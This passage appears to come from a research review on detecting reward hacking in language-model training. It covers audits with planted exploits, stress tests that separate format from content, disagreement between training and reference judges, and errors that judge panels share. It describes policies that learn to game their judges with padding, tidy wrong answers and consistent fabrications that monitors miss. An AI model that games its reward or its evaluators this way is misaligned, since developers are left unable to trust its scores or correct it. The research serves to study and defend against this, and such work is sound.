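The better of the monitor's two versions found exploitation in all six runs. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 120 steps in total, and 82 of those came from the fixed-format run, where the habit spread gradually and the onset is hard to define. Four of the six estimates fell inside the interval. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the exploitation in three of the runs.

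Comparing early and late answers seems to matter a great deal. In a development run with a different model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last steps and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116. A person who reads only the latest top-scoring answers could make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues advise auditors to find a suspicious feature, count it at several points in training, and then read closely where it begins to rise.

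The test did not measure false alarms, because it covered only the six runs with exploitation. An agent that always reported exploitation would also have caught all six. The agent sometimes gave the wrong cause too. In the run with polite phrases, it identified the cause as padding with comments about the answer itself. A developer who relied on this diagnosis and counted that kind of padding would have got the wrong exploit rate, even though the agent estimated the onset well.

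### Changing the form and keeping the content

An auditor who suspects that headings or bullet points are earning the score can remove them and ask the judge again. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this idea into an automatic procedure. For each answer, a program makes five versions with a different format and the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. It also makes five versions that keep the format but paraphrase the content or reduce it to its key information. The judge scores them all. If $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ are the average drops in score, the test computes

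$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

and flags the answer if $G$ is above a threshold, set at 0.6. Suppose changing the format costs an answer three points and changing the content costs it one. Then $G$ is 0.75, and the test flags the answer.

The rewrites have to work as intended. Akter and colleagues used other models to check that the rewrites kept the original meaning, and people agreed that they did in 87% of the examples they read. When format rewrites failed the automatic checks, the share of honest answers that the method flagged rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

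The content versions are harder to justify. A faithful paraphrase is about as good as the original, so a fair judge should score it about the same, which makes $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ small and raises $G$ even for an honest answer. When a rewrite raises the score, $G$ can also fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues describe. In their own example of exploitation, the format drop is 0.31 and the content drop is −0.12, which makes $G$ about 1.6.

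The paper reports a precision (the share of flagged examples that really were exploits) of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% on 1,200 language examples labelled by people. These figures are for the full system, which combines the stress test with checks on the reasoning in answers and on how closely the judge's scores follow human ones. But they are identical to the result for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, and an average of eight different results can't equal the best one. Elsewhere the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system on the same 1,200 examples, which fits the eight results much better.

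The figures for reinforcement learning in games and simulated robots also warrant caution. The paper reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for the stress test in these settings. But *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same two numbers for a set of six detectors that didn't include the stress test.

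Even if the language figures are right, precision would be lower where exploits are rarer than in the labelled examples, about 17% of which were exploits. Among 10,000 outputs with 480 exploits, a method with 78.6% recall would find 377. If it also flagged 6.2% of the other 9,520 outputs, it would add 590 false alarms. Only 39% of the flagged outputs would then be exploits, so someone would still have to read each one before counting it.

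### Predicting which exploit comes first

All of these methods look for exploits after the policy has started to produce them. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict exploits before training by multiplying how often the policy produces a pattern, such as a bare claim to be correct, by how often the judge accepts it (the product described earlier). They gave each judge a typical example of every pattern on 471 maths problems to measure acceptance, and sampled 4,000 answers from the policy to measure how often it produced each pattern.

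In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest product of the policy's rate of producing it and the judge's rate of accepting it. The acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in six runs, and the production rate alone in two. Lyu and colleagues then set up six further runs in which the two rates pointed to different patterns, and the product identified the first exploited pattern in all six. In one, the policy produced one pattern 2.1% of the time and another 0.6%, while the judge accepted the first 61% of the time and the second 90%. With 256 answers per step, that gives 3.3 rewards per step for the first pattern and about 1.4 for the second, and the policy exploited the more common pattern first. In another run, the policy exploited the rarer pattern first because the judge accepted it three times as often.

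By the rule of three, if a pattern never appears in 4,000 answers, the policy probably produces it less than 0.075% of the time. Even a judge that always accepted the pattern would then reward it at most 0.19 times per step on average. In the main runs, no pattern expected to earn fewer than 1.92 rewards per step took hold, so 4,000 answers were enough to show that an absent pattern was unlikely to take hold.

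A developer could use this product to decide which weakness to repair first, but repairing one may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the policy was exploiting in two runs, the policy switched to another 10 or 20 steps later. The product also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more readily appeared later and sometimes replaced the first.

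The conditions were quite artificial. Before Lyu and colleagues seeded the patterns, the policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and no exploitation occurred in three runs without seeding. They also tested only one small policy, on maths problems with known answers. For these problems, an answer with no solution is clearly wrong, so the judge makes an error whenever it accepts one. For literature reviews, the developer could still count how often the policy writes in a confident tone and how often the judge passes such reviews. But she couldn't multiply the two rates to predict an exploit until she knew how many of those reviews deserved to pass.

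### Exploits that nobody recognises

The main objection to audits is that an auditor can find only the exploits she can recognise. Lyu and colleagues searched for a fixed list of patterns, and the biases in CHERRL all leave visible marks in the text. A policy that learned to overstate its sources' findings, in different words each time, would be much harder to spot. An auditor who finds no exploits may therefore have missed subtle ones.

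Planted exploits measure how much auditors miss only for the kinds of exploit that the developer plants, and recall can differ enormously between kinds. Dong tested an automatic check that compares the numbers in a scientific report with their sources. It flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their own results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in the report, results file and log. The recall that a developer measured for this check would therefore depend heavily on the mix of exploits planted. It would be 100% with only contradictions, 0% with only consistent fabrications, and 66% with both kinds in Dong's proportions.

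A model auditor flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, so using a different kind of auditor can help a lot. Dong could learn this only by first thinking of consistent fabrications.

The stress test has a similar weakness. It found 76% of the exploits that depended on format, but only 11% to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations. Akter and colleagues' full system found 71% to 75% of these, mostly because it also compared the judge's scores with human ones. But this comparison can only expose an invented citation if the human raters notice that it is invented.

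Acting on an audit can make its recall figure obsolete. Suppose the 800 exploits in the earlier example consist of 480 that the auditors always recognise and 320 that they never do. Planted exploits in the same proportions would give a recall of 60%, and the estimate of 800 would be right. The developer then trains the policy until the 480 are gone. In the next audit they find nothing, so dividing by 60% gives an estimate of zero, although 320 exploits remain.

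A better test is to have someone other than the auditors plant a bias in the judge and train a policy against that judge, without telling them what the bias is. The exploits then come from training, as real ones do. Wang and colleagues' agent passed a test like this on all six runs, which is more convincing than finding examples that a person wrote. But a person still has to choose the bias, so the test can't cover kinds of exploit that no one has thought of.

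A random sample of expert ratings avoids part of this problem, because an expert can reject a bad report without knowing why the judge passed it. But in the earlier example, 185 bad reports passed with no identifiable trick. These may be ordinary mistakes by the judge or exploits that nobody has recognised yet, and another audit by the same auditor is unlikely to distinguish between them.

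## Measuring exploitation by disagreement between judges

The developer trains the policy against one judge and, at intervals, has judges from other model families score the same outputs. If the gap between their scores and the first judge's widens, she treats this as exploitation, because a trick fitted to one judge's weaknesses should work less well on a judge with different ones. Unlike an auditor, who must recognise a trick to count it, a second judge only has to reject outputs that the first one passed. Model judges are also much cheaper than experts, so the developer can repeat the comparison throughout training.

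Re-scoring outputs once with a different judge can overturn a result. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) tested a way of running language agents continuously. All seven models scored higher in this mode with the original judge, by up to 8.4%, but lower with a judge from another family. The two judges' rankings of the models were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07). Six of the models had been trained on a judge's scores, but the result also reversed for the seventh, a base model without that training. The judges' preferences must therefore have differed from the start. A single measurement of the gap between judges can't separate such differences from exploitation, so the developer needs to know how the gap changes.

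A gain can also persist when a different judge re-scores the outputs. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), automatically rewriting an agent's prompt raised its score on 12 new tasks by 0.069 according to judges from the model family used for optimisation, and by 0.129 according to Claude Opus 4.8. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the real gain was larger, but the result gives no sign that the agent had only exploited the original judges.

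The reference judge has to be kept out of training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, trained policies with two judges and ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. The best of these policies scored 0.364 on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, while the best policy trained with a single judge scored 0.339. But GPT-4o-mini graded this test and was also a training judge in some runs. Disagreement between the two training judges is also no longer a useful measure for such a policy, because the policy was trained only on answers on which they roughly agreed.

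### The Scale AI panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a detailed study of this method in May 2026. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions that each had their own rubric. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b. The *reference panel* consisted of three judges not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All judges received the same grading instructions.

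Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed with it on 92.1% in both domains. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were in the policy's favour. In 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts, it gave credit that the panel's majority would have refused.

To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had started to credit during a window of training. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject:

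$$E = \frac{\sum_{k \in N} w_k J_k}{\sum_{k \in N} w_k}$$

Here $N$ is the set of newly credited criteria, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, start of window | Training judge, end of window | Panel, end of window |
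|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to call a doctor | 5 | Not met | Met | All accept |
| Explains how to take a temperature and what counts as a fever | 3 | Not met | Met | All reject |
| Warns against aspirin | 2 | Not met | Met | Two reject, one accepts |
| Suggests fluids | 1 | Met | Met | All reject |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10. Of these, the whole panel rejects only the one about temperature, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. A majority rule would also count the aspirin warning and give 50%. The panel also rejects the advice on fluids, but the training judge already credited it at the start of the window, so it doesn't count.

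With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it was 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A weak judge makes random errors, so some criteria gain credit by accident in every window. The rate of 39% therefore doesn't mean that the policy had learned to exploit the judge by the first measurement. The rate can also rise without any new exploitation. Suppose that in each window, 40 criteria gain credit by accident and 40 others lose it. If the policy also genuinely satisfies 60 new criteria in an early window, the rate is 40/100, or 40%. If it genuinely satisfies only 20 new criteria in a later window, the rate is 40/60,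 or 67%, although the judge makes as many errors as before.

But such accidents cancel out in the average score, so they can't explain why the training judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had stopped. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 350, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Judged by the panel, the policy was still much better than at the start. Exploitation accounted for a growing share of the later gains but did not erase the earlier ones. Each configuration had only one training run, so small differences between runs may be due to chance.

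### How well the panel matches other evidence

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level. Both scores roughly followed the panel's reward. This is useful support for the panel's reward because physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, though the grader was another OpenAI model.

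A comparison with human experts gives less reason to trust the panel over the stronger training judge, gpt-oss-120b, than over the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini. In both medicine and science, experts marked about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs as pass or fail. On a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight (macro-F1, where 100 is perfect), the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored somewhat lower, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as the panel, with 80.2 and 80.1. When the panel rejects something that gpt-oss-120b credited, these labels don't show which of them is right. The disagreement rates of 15–28% with gpt-oss-120b may therefore include many cases where the panel is wrong.

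Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a conservative lower bound because all three panel members must reject a criterion before it counts. This rule leaves out many disputed cases. It may also miss some exploits, because panel member GPT-5.4 and both training judges come from OpenAI. If GPT-5.4 shares a training judge's weakness, its acceptance alone can keep an exploit out of the count. But the rates are a lower bound only if the panel's unanimous rejections are nearly always correct, and its unanimous verdicts matched the experts no better than its individual members did.

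The criteria that the panel rejected fell into three main groups. In the first, a criterion had several parts and the training judge gave full credit when the answer met only some of them, as with the baby's temperature above. In the second, the judge credited a claim that the answer implied but never stated. In the third, it accepted a related concept or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each case, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses. GPT-5.4's prompt required it to begin each diagnosis by saying that the training judge had failed, so this classification could not reveal cases where the panel was at fault.

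### Judging with and without the rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric is poor. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. The same three panel models judged the answers with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

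The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's on completeness, but 0.85 lower on accuracy, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. Their overall rating was 3.89, compared with 4.91 for the original model. Because the same models served as judges in both comparisons, the reversal must come from what they were asked to assess.

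The rubrics give a plausible explanation. Of the total weight across 12,956 criteria, 90.2% rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or certain formatting, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

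*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine but attributes much of it to the way rubrics add up points. If each criterion earns points separately, a policy can make up for a missed emergency referral by adding reminders to rest and drink water. Training Qwen3-4B on summed criteria raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. On a separate set of physician-written criteria that assess whether the answer gets the main decision right, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, the advice to call emergency services first appeared after 2,165 characters.

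Grouping the original criteria, so that a group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised the second score to 34.9. This recovered about a third of the loss with the wording of the criteria unchanged, so the loss probably comes from both what the rubric omits and how it adds up points. The result also limits what the HealthBench check above can show, because a policy can gain on HealthBench's detailed criteria while getting more of the main decisions wrong.

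A judge without a rubric still favors some kinds of answers, however. In the Scale AI study, its instructions were to rate five qualities, including conciseness, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These preferences are sensible, but they count against the kind of answer that rubric training produces. A reader who wanted a thorough list of possible causes might reasonably prefer the trained policy.

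Judges without a rubric can also contradict each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers from trained policies with answers from the original model, without a rubric, and counted how often each judge preferred the original. It didn't count ties or verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers the original | GPT-5.6-luna prefers the original |
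|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, a developer would conclude that training had been either a great success or a failure, depending on which judge she used. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained policy. Its writing may have improved, or it may have learned something that both judges overrate. To find out, she would need evidence independent of the judges, such as ratings by readers.

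### A measure from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge at all, the *self-internalization gap*. They show the policy the rubric and let it write an answer. Then they calculate how probable the policy finds that same answer with the rubric in front of it and without it. If the policy would have written much the same answer anyway, the two probabilities are close. For a prompt $x$, a rubric $\mathcal{R}$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), the gap can be written as

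$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \mathcal{R})\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the answer. Suppose the policy gives each token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.2 without it. Then $\Delta$ is the logarithm of 0.2/0.5, or −0.92. If training raises the second probability to 0.4, $\Delta$ rises to −0.22. A value closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write, without help, the answers it would write with the rubric.

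In each of the four main runs, the correlation between this measure and the panel's reward across checkpoints was 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise during training can easily correlate highly, so it is better evidence that they also began to fall at about the same time. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, the measure peaked at the same step as the panel's reward for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps earlier for the largest. A developer could have used the measure to decide when to stop training, without paying for a panel.

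The measure would be meaningless if the gap closed because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in both runs with GPT-4o-mini. The panel's reward for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, far above its reward for the answers the policy wrote without the rubric.

But the measure can't detect faults in the rubric, because it compares the policy only with the same policy when it is shown the rubric. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept shrinking even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

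It also stops being an independent check if a developer trains on it. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), from the same team, do something close to this in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*. They train a policy that can't see the rubric to match the probabilities of a frozen copy that can. This worked about as well as training with a judge, with an average gain of 6.1 points across two medical tests, compared with 5.9. For a policy trained this way, a small gap mostly shows that the training worked as designed.

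### Why a widening gap points to exploitation

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, published in August, used a single reference judge and tracked its scores more closely over time. They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, score the same answers every 20 steps. The reported results cover only test questions that did not appear in training, although the science training set was built from the same collection as the science test. They followed four measures:

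- the reference judge's score, as the best available estimate of quality
- the training judge's score minus the reference judge's score
- the *overclaim fraction*, which is the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the reference judge rejects
- the reward on the training questions, to check that a remedy hasn't simply slowed learning

In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter policy, both judges' scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to as much as 44. In science, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

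On the medical answers at step 600, the training judge credited 87.7% of the criteria and the reference judge 48.7%, a gap of 39 points. The overclaim fraction, the share that only the training judge credited, was 41.5%. Only the reference judge credited another 2.5%, and subtracting this from the overclaim fraction gives the 39-point gap. Nearly all the disagreement was therefore in the policy's favour. The overclaim fraction covers every criterion, old and new, so it isn't comparable with the Scale AI exploitation rate.

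Yang and colleagues used these measures to test a remedy that leaves a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each step, so that no trick works every time. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the late reference score from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The medical gain could be chance, since two runs of a smaller policy with the same setting finished at 23.1% and 26.2%. The reward on the medical training questions was 98.0% without the remedy and 97.6% with it, so a developer could have learned almost nothing about the remedy's effect from that reward alone.

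### The fixed-bias argument

The reference judge has biases too, so Yang and colleagues interpret only the growth of the gap, not its size. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's curve by a constant, so it can't make the two curves diverge.

The equation from Wang and colleagues helps to show what this argument needs. If each judge's score is the sum of true quality, bias and noise, true quality cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Averaged over many outputs at training step $t$, the gap is

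$$\text{gap}(t) = \bar{B}_{\text{train}}(t) - \bar{B}_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

where each $\bar{B}$ is a judge's average bias on the outputs the policy produces at that step. If the gap grows, at least one of these averages has changed. To conclude that the training judge's bias has grown by the same amount, the developer has to assume that the reference judge's average bias stays fixed while the policy changes.

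This is a strong assumption, because a judge's average bias can change even if the judge doesn't. Suppose the reference judge deducts two points too many for every extra thousand characters. If the policy's answers grow from 2,000 characters to 6,000, the average excess deduction grows by eight points. The reference score could then fall and the gap could widen even if the extra text were useful and the training judge scored it fairly. Answers do get much longer in these experiments. In the science run without the remedy, every late answer reached the length limit. If the reference judge instead overrates the same long answers as the training judge, both biases grow together and the exploitation doesn't show up in the gap.

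A policy that gets worse can also widen the gap while error rates stay constant, but then both judges' scores fall. If error rates are constant and each judge passes good outputs more often than bad ones, the two scores always move in the same direction. Constant error rates therefore can't explain a training score that rises while the reference score falls, as happened in the medical run. That pattern is better evidence of exploitation than a widening gap alone because it means at least one judge's error rates have changed, though it doesn't show which judge's.

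Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails if the reference judge's errors change with the policy. They also inspected the outputs and found that, for the policy trained without the remedy, answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Few readers would call that an improvement, so the reference judge's lower scores were probably correct in this case.

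When the change is less obvious, the developer can test the assumption by having experts rate random samples of the policy's answers from before and after the gap widened. If the reference judge overrates the policy by five points in both samples, its bias has stayed fixed on average, and the growth of the gap is a fair estimate of exploitation. The expert labels in the Scale AI study don't allow this test because they cover answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not the trained policies.

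## Errors that judges share

A panel of judges can reveal an exploit only if at least one member rejects it. If three judges each pass 75% of the 300 bad reports in the running example and err independently, a bad report passes all three with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so about 127 reports do. If the judges all make the same mistakes, 225 reports pass all three. When one of the three is the training judge and the other two are the reference, independent errors lead at least one reference judge to reject about 98 of the 225 bad reports that the training judge passed. If the errors are fully shared, the reference judges reject none of them, and the developer sees the same agreement as if the policy had no exploits.

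Confidence in panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that if voters are each right more often than not and vote independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Model judges often meet the first condition, but recent tests show that their votes are far from independent.

### The effective number of judges

The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel. To calculate it, record whether each judge was wrong on each item, and let $\varphi$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges go wrong on exactly the same items. If each judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $k$ judges has variance

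$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)\varphi\big)$$

while the average over $n$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge was wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would hardly help, because the result cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

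All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges all gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). For independent judges of the same accuracy, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of the 29 mistakes may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the effective number of judges was only 2.67.

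Choosing judges from different companies didn't stop them from sharing errors. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before they answered raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.46.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which they built from five small open models with two prompts each. These ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, made fewer errors, choosing the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

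A developer would probably pick models like these for a reference panel, and such a correlation between the errors of the training judge and a reference judge would lower the count of exploits. If two judges each pass a share $p$ of the bad reports, and their errors on those reports have correlation $\varphi$, the share that passes both is $p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p)$. Suppose a training judge and a reference judge each pass 75% of 300 bad reports. With independent errors, 169 reports pass both, so the reference judge rejects 56 of the 225 that the training judge passed. With a correlation of 0.56, 200 pass both and the reference judge rejects only 25. The measured disagreement falls by more than half, although each judge is as accurate as before.

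Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and tested whether the judges significantly preferred the better ones. For one category of questions, the preference was significant in 79% of the draws when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair as a single observation. A developer who compares two policies should therefore base the sample size on the number of outputs rather than the number of votes.

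The effective number measures how precise the panel's average is, and a higher number doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Adding five small open models to six strong ones raised it from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak judges make many mistakes that other judges don't share. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

The effective number of judges can rise as their verdicts get worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed some labels to simulate a group of judges failing together on up to 20% of the data. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while accuracy on verdicts with at least 75% support fell to 79%. If five of ten judges fail on the same items and the other five don't, errors become more similar within each group and less similar across groups. There are 20 pairs of judges within the groups and 25 across them, so the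 average correlation can fall, which raises the effective number.

It isn't clear why judges share errors. They may have learned the same misconceptions, or some items may be hard for everyone. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items in three datasets. Independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such item in each, but the paper cautions that differences in difficulty could also explain the clustering. Kohli tried to rule out difficulty by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally often. The average correlation between judges' errors fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the correlation, though difficulty for models could explain more. The cause makes no immediate difference to someone counting exploits, because a bad report that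 every judge passes produces no disagreement either way.

### Near-perfect agreement on Brazilian law

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on written exams for aspiring judges in Brazil. Four model judges marked the answers against the official rubrics, and their rankings of the 23 models were almost identical. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.984. Pires and colleagues conclude that this agreement validates the method and suggests that the model judges respond to real differences in quality.

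The ranking may well be right, but the agreement is weak evidence for it. The candidates ranged from small open models that averaged 1.8 points out of 10 to the best at nearly 7, and judges with quite different faults could agree on much of that order. Averaging over 74 questions also removes accidental errors but not preferences the judges share, such as one for long or formal answers. Pires and colleagues list as limitations that agreement isn't correctness and that the judges may reward such features, and they leave a comparison with human markers for later.

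In one check on the judges, GPT-5.2 wrote answers with access to the official rubric, and the judges gave these an average of 9.96. So the judges recognise answers that cover the rubric. The check doesn't show whether they would reject an answer that mentions everything in the rubric but gets the law wrong. Training on a rubric might produce such answers.

### Training towards shared errors

The studies above measured errors on fixed sets of items, but Zhou measured them on answers from a policy trained against a judge, which is the case that matters for exploitation. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small model that also served as its own judge. It wrote four answers to each arithmetic question and graded them without an answer key. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low, which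 leaves more room for exploits.

A program compared the final answers with the answer key, and neither the judge nor the training process had access to this check. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In a control experiment, Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead of the judge. Accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the judge's reward caused the inflation. The wrong answers that passed after training were tidy and on average shorter than those that had passed before, so a search for padding would have missed them.

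Zhou then gave the same answers to other judges. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three training runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three | 44% | 55% |

The policy had never trained against Llama or Gemma, yet both accepted more of its wrong answers than before. A strict panel, which passes an answer only if all three judges accept it, passed 55% of the wrong answers. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have passed 47%. Llama alone passed 57%, so adding the other two judges lowered the rate by less than two percentage points. The table shows the panel's best run, and its average over the three runs was 65%.

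Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the 300 bad reports look plausible. Each judge passes all of those and half of the rest, independently of the other judges. Each judge then passes 75%, as before, but 150 + 150 × 0.125, or about 169, pass all three instead of 127. If training makes all 300 look plausible, every judge passes all of them, and no voting rule can help because the votes are identical.

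Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by a fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, which took no part in training, also rose from 56% to 85%. The policy had found wrong answers that all three judges accepted, and a fourth judge was more likely to accept them too.

Exploitation doesn't always occur, however. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and hardly changed in the other two. A single training run without exploitation is therefore poor evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

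### A judge that answers first

The training judge could have caught most of these mistakes, since it solved 93% of the problems itself with its reasoning switched on. When Zhou told it to solve each problem independently and reject any answer it was unsure of, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made it write down its own answer before comparing the two, and passed the policy's answer only if they matched. This cut the false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer the whole time.

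This comparison used 128 questions, so 0.012 is roughly one wrong answer. But the rate was also about 1% in a stricter version on the full test set, where the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge no longer being anchored to the policy's answer. The new rule also replaced the judge's verdict with a simple comparison, so an answer could no longer pass by being persuasive.

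The protection has a clear limit. If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

$$\text{FPR} \leq 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the share of problems the judge solves correctly, counting only those the policy got wrong. For a judge that solves 93% of them, the limit is 7%. Zhou also used the stricter version as the training reward, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so the reward prevented exploitation without teaching arithmetic.

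This remedy was weaker in Zhou's test on code. Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs for 120 problems, and hidden tests checked them. Without any training, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs, while Gemma-3-12B accepted 60.0% of them and Qwen3-8B accepted 25.7%. All three models accepted the same 16.4% of the wrong programs, which is 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent.

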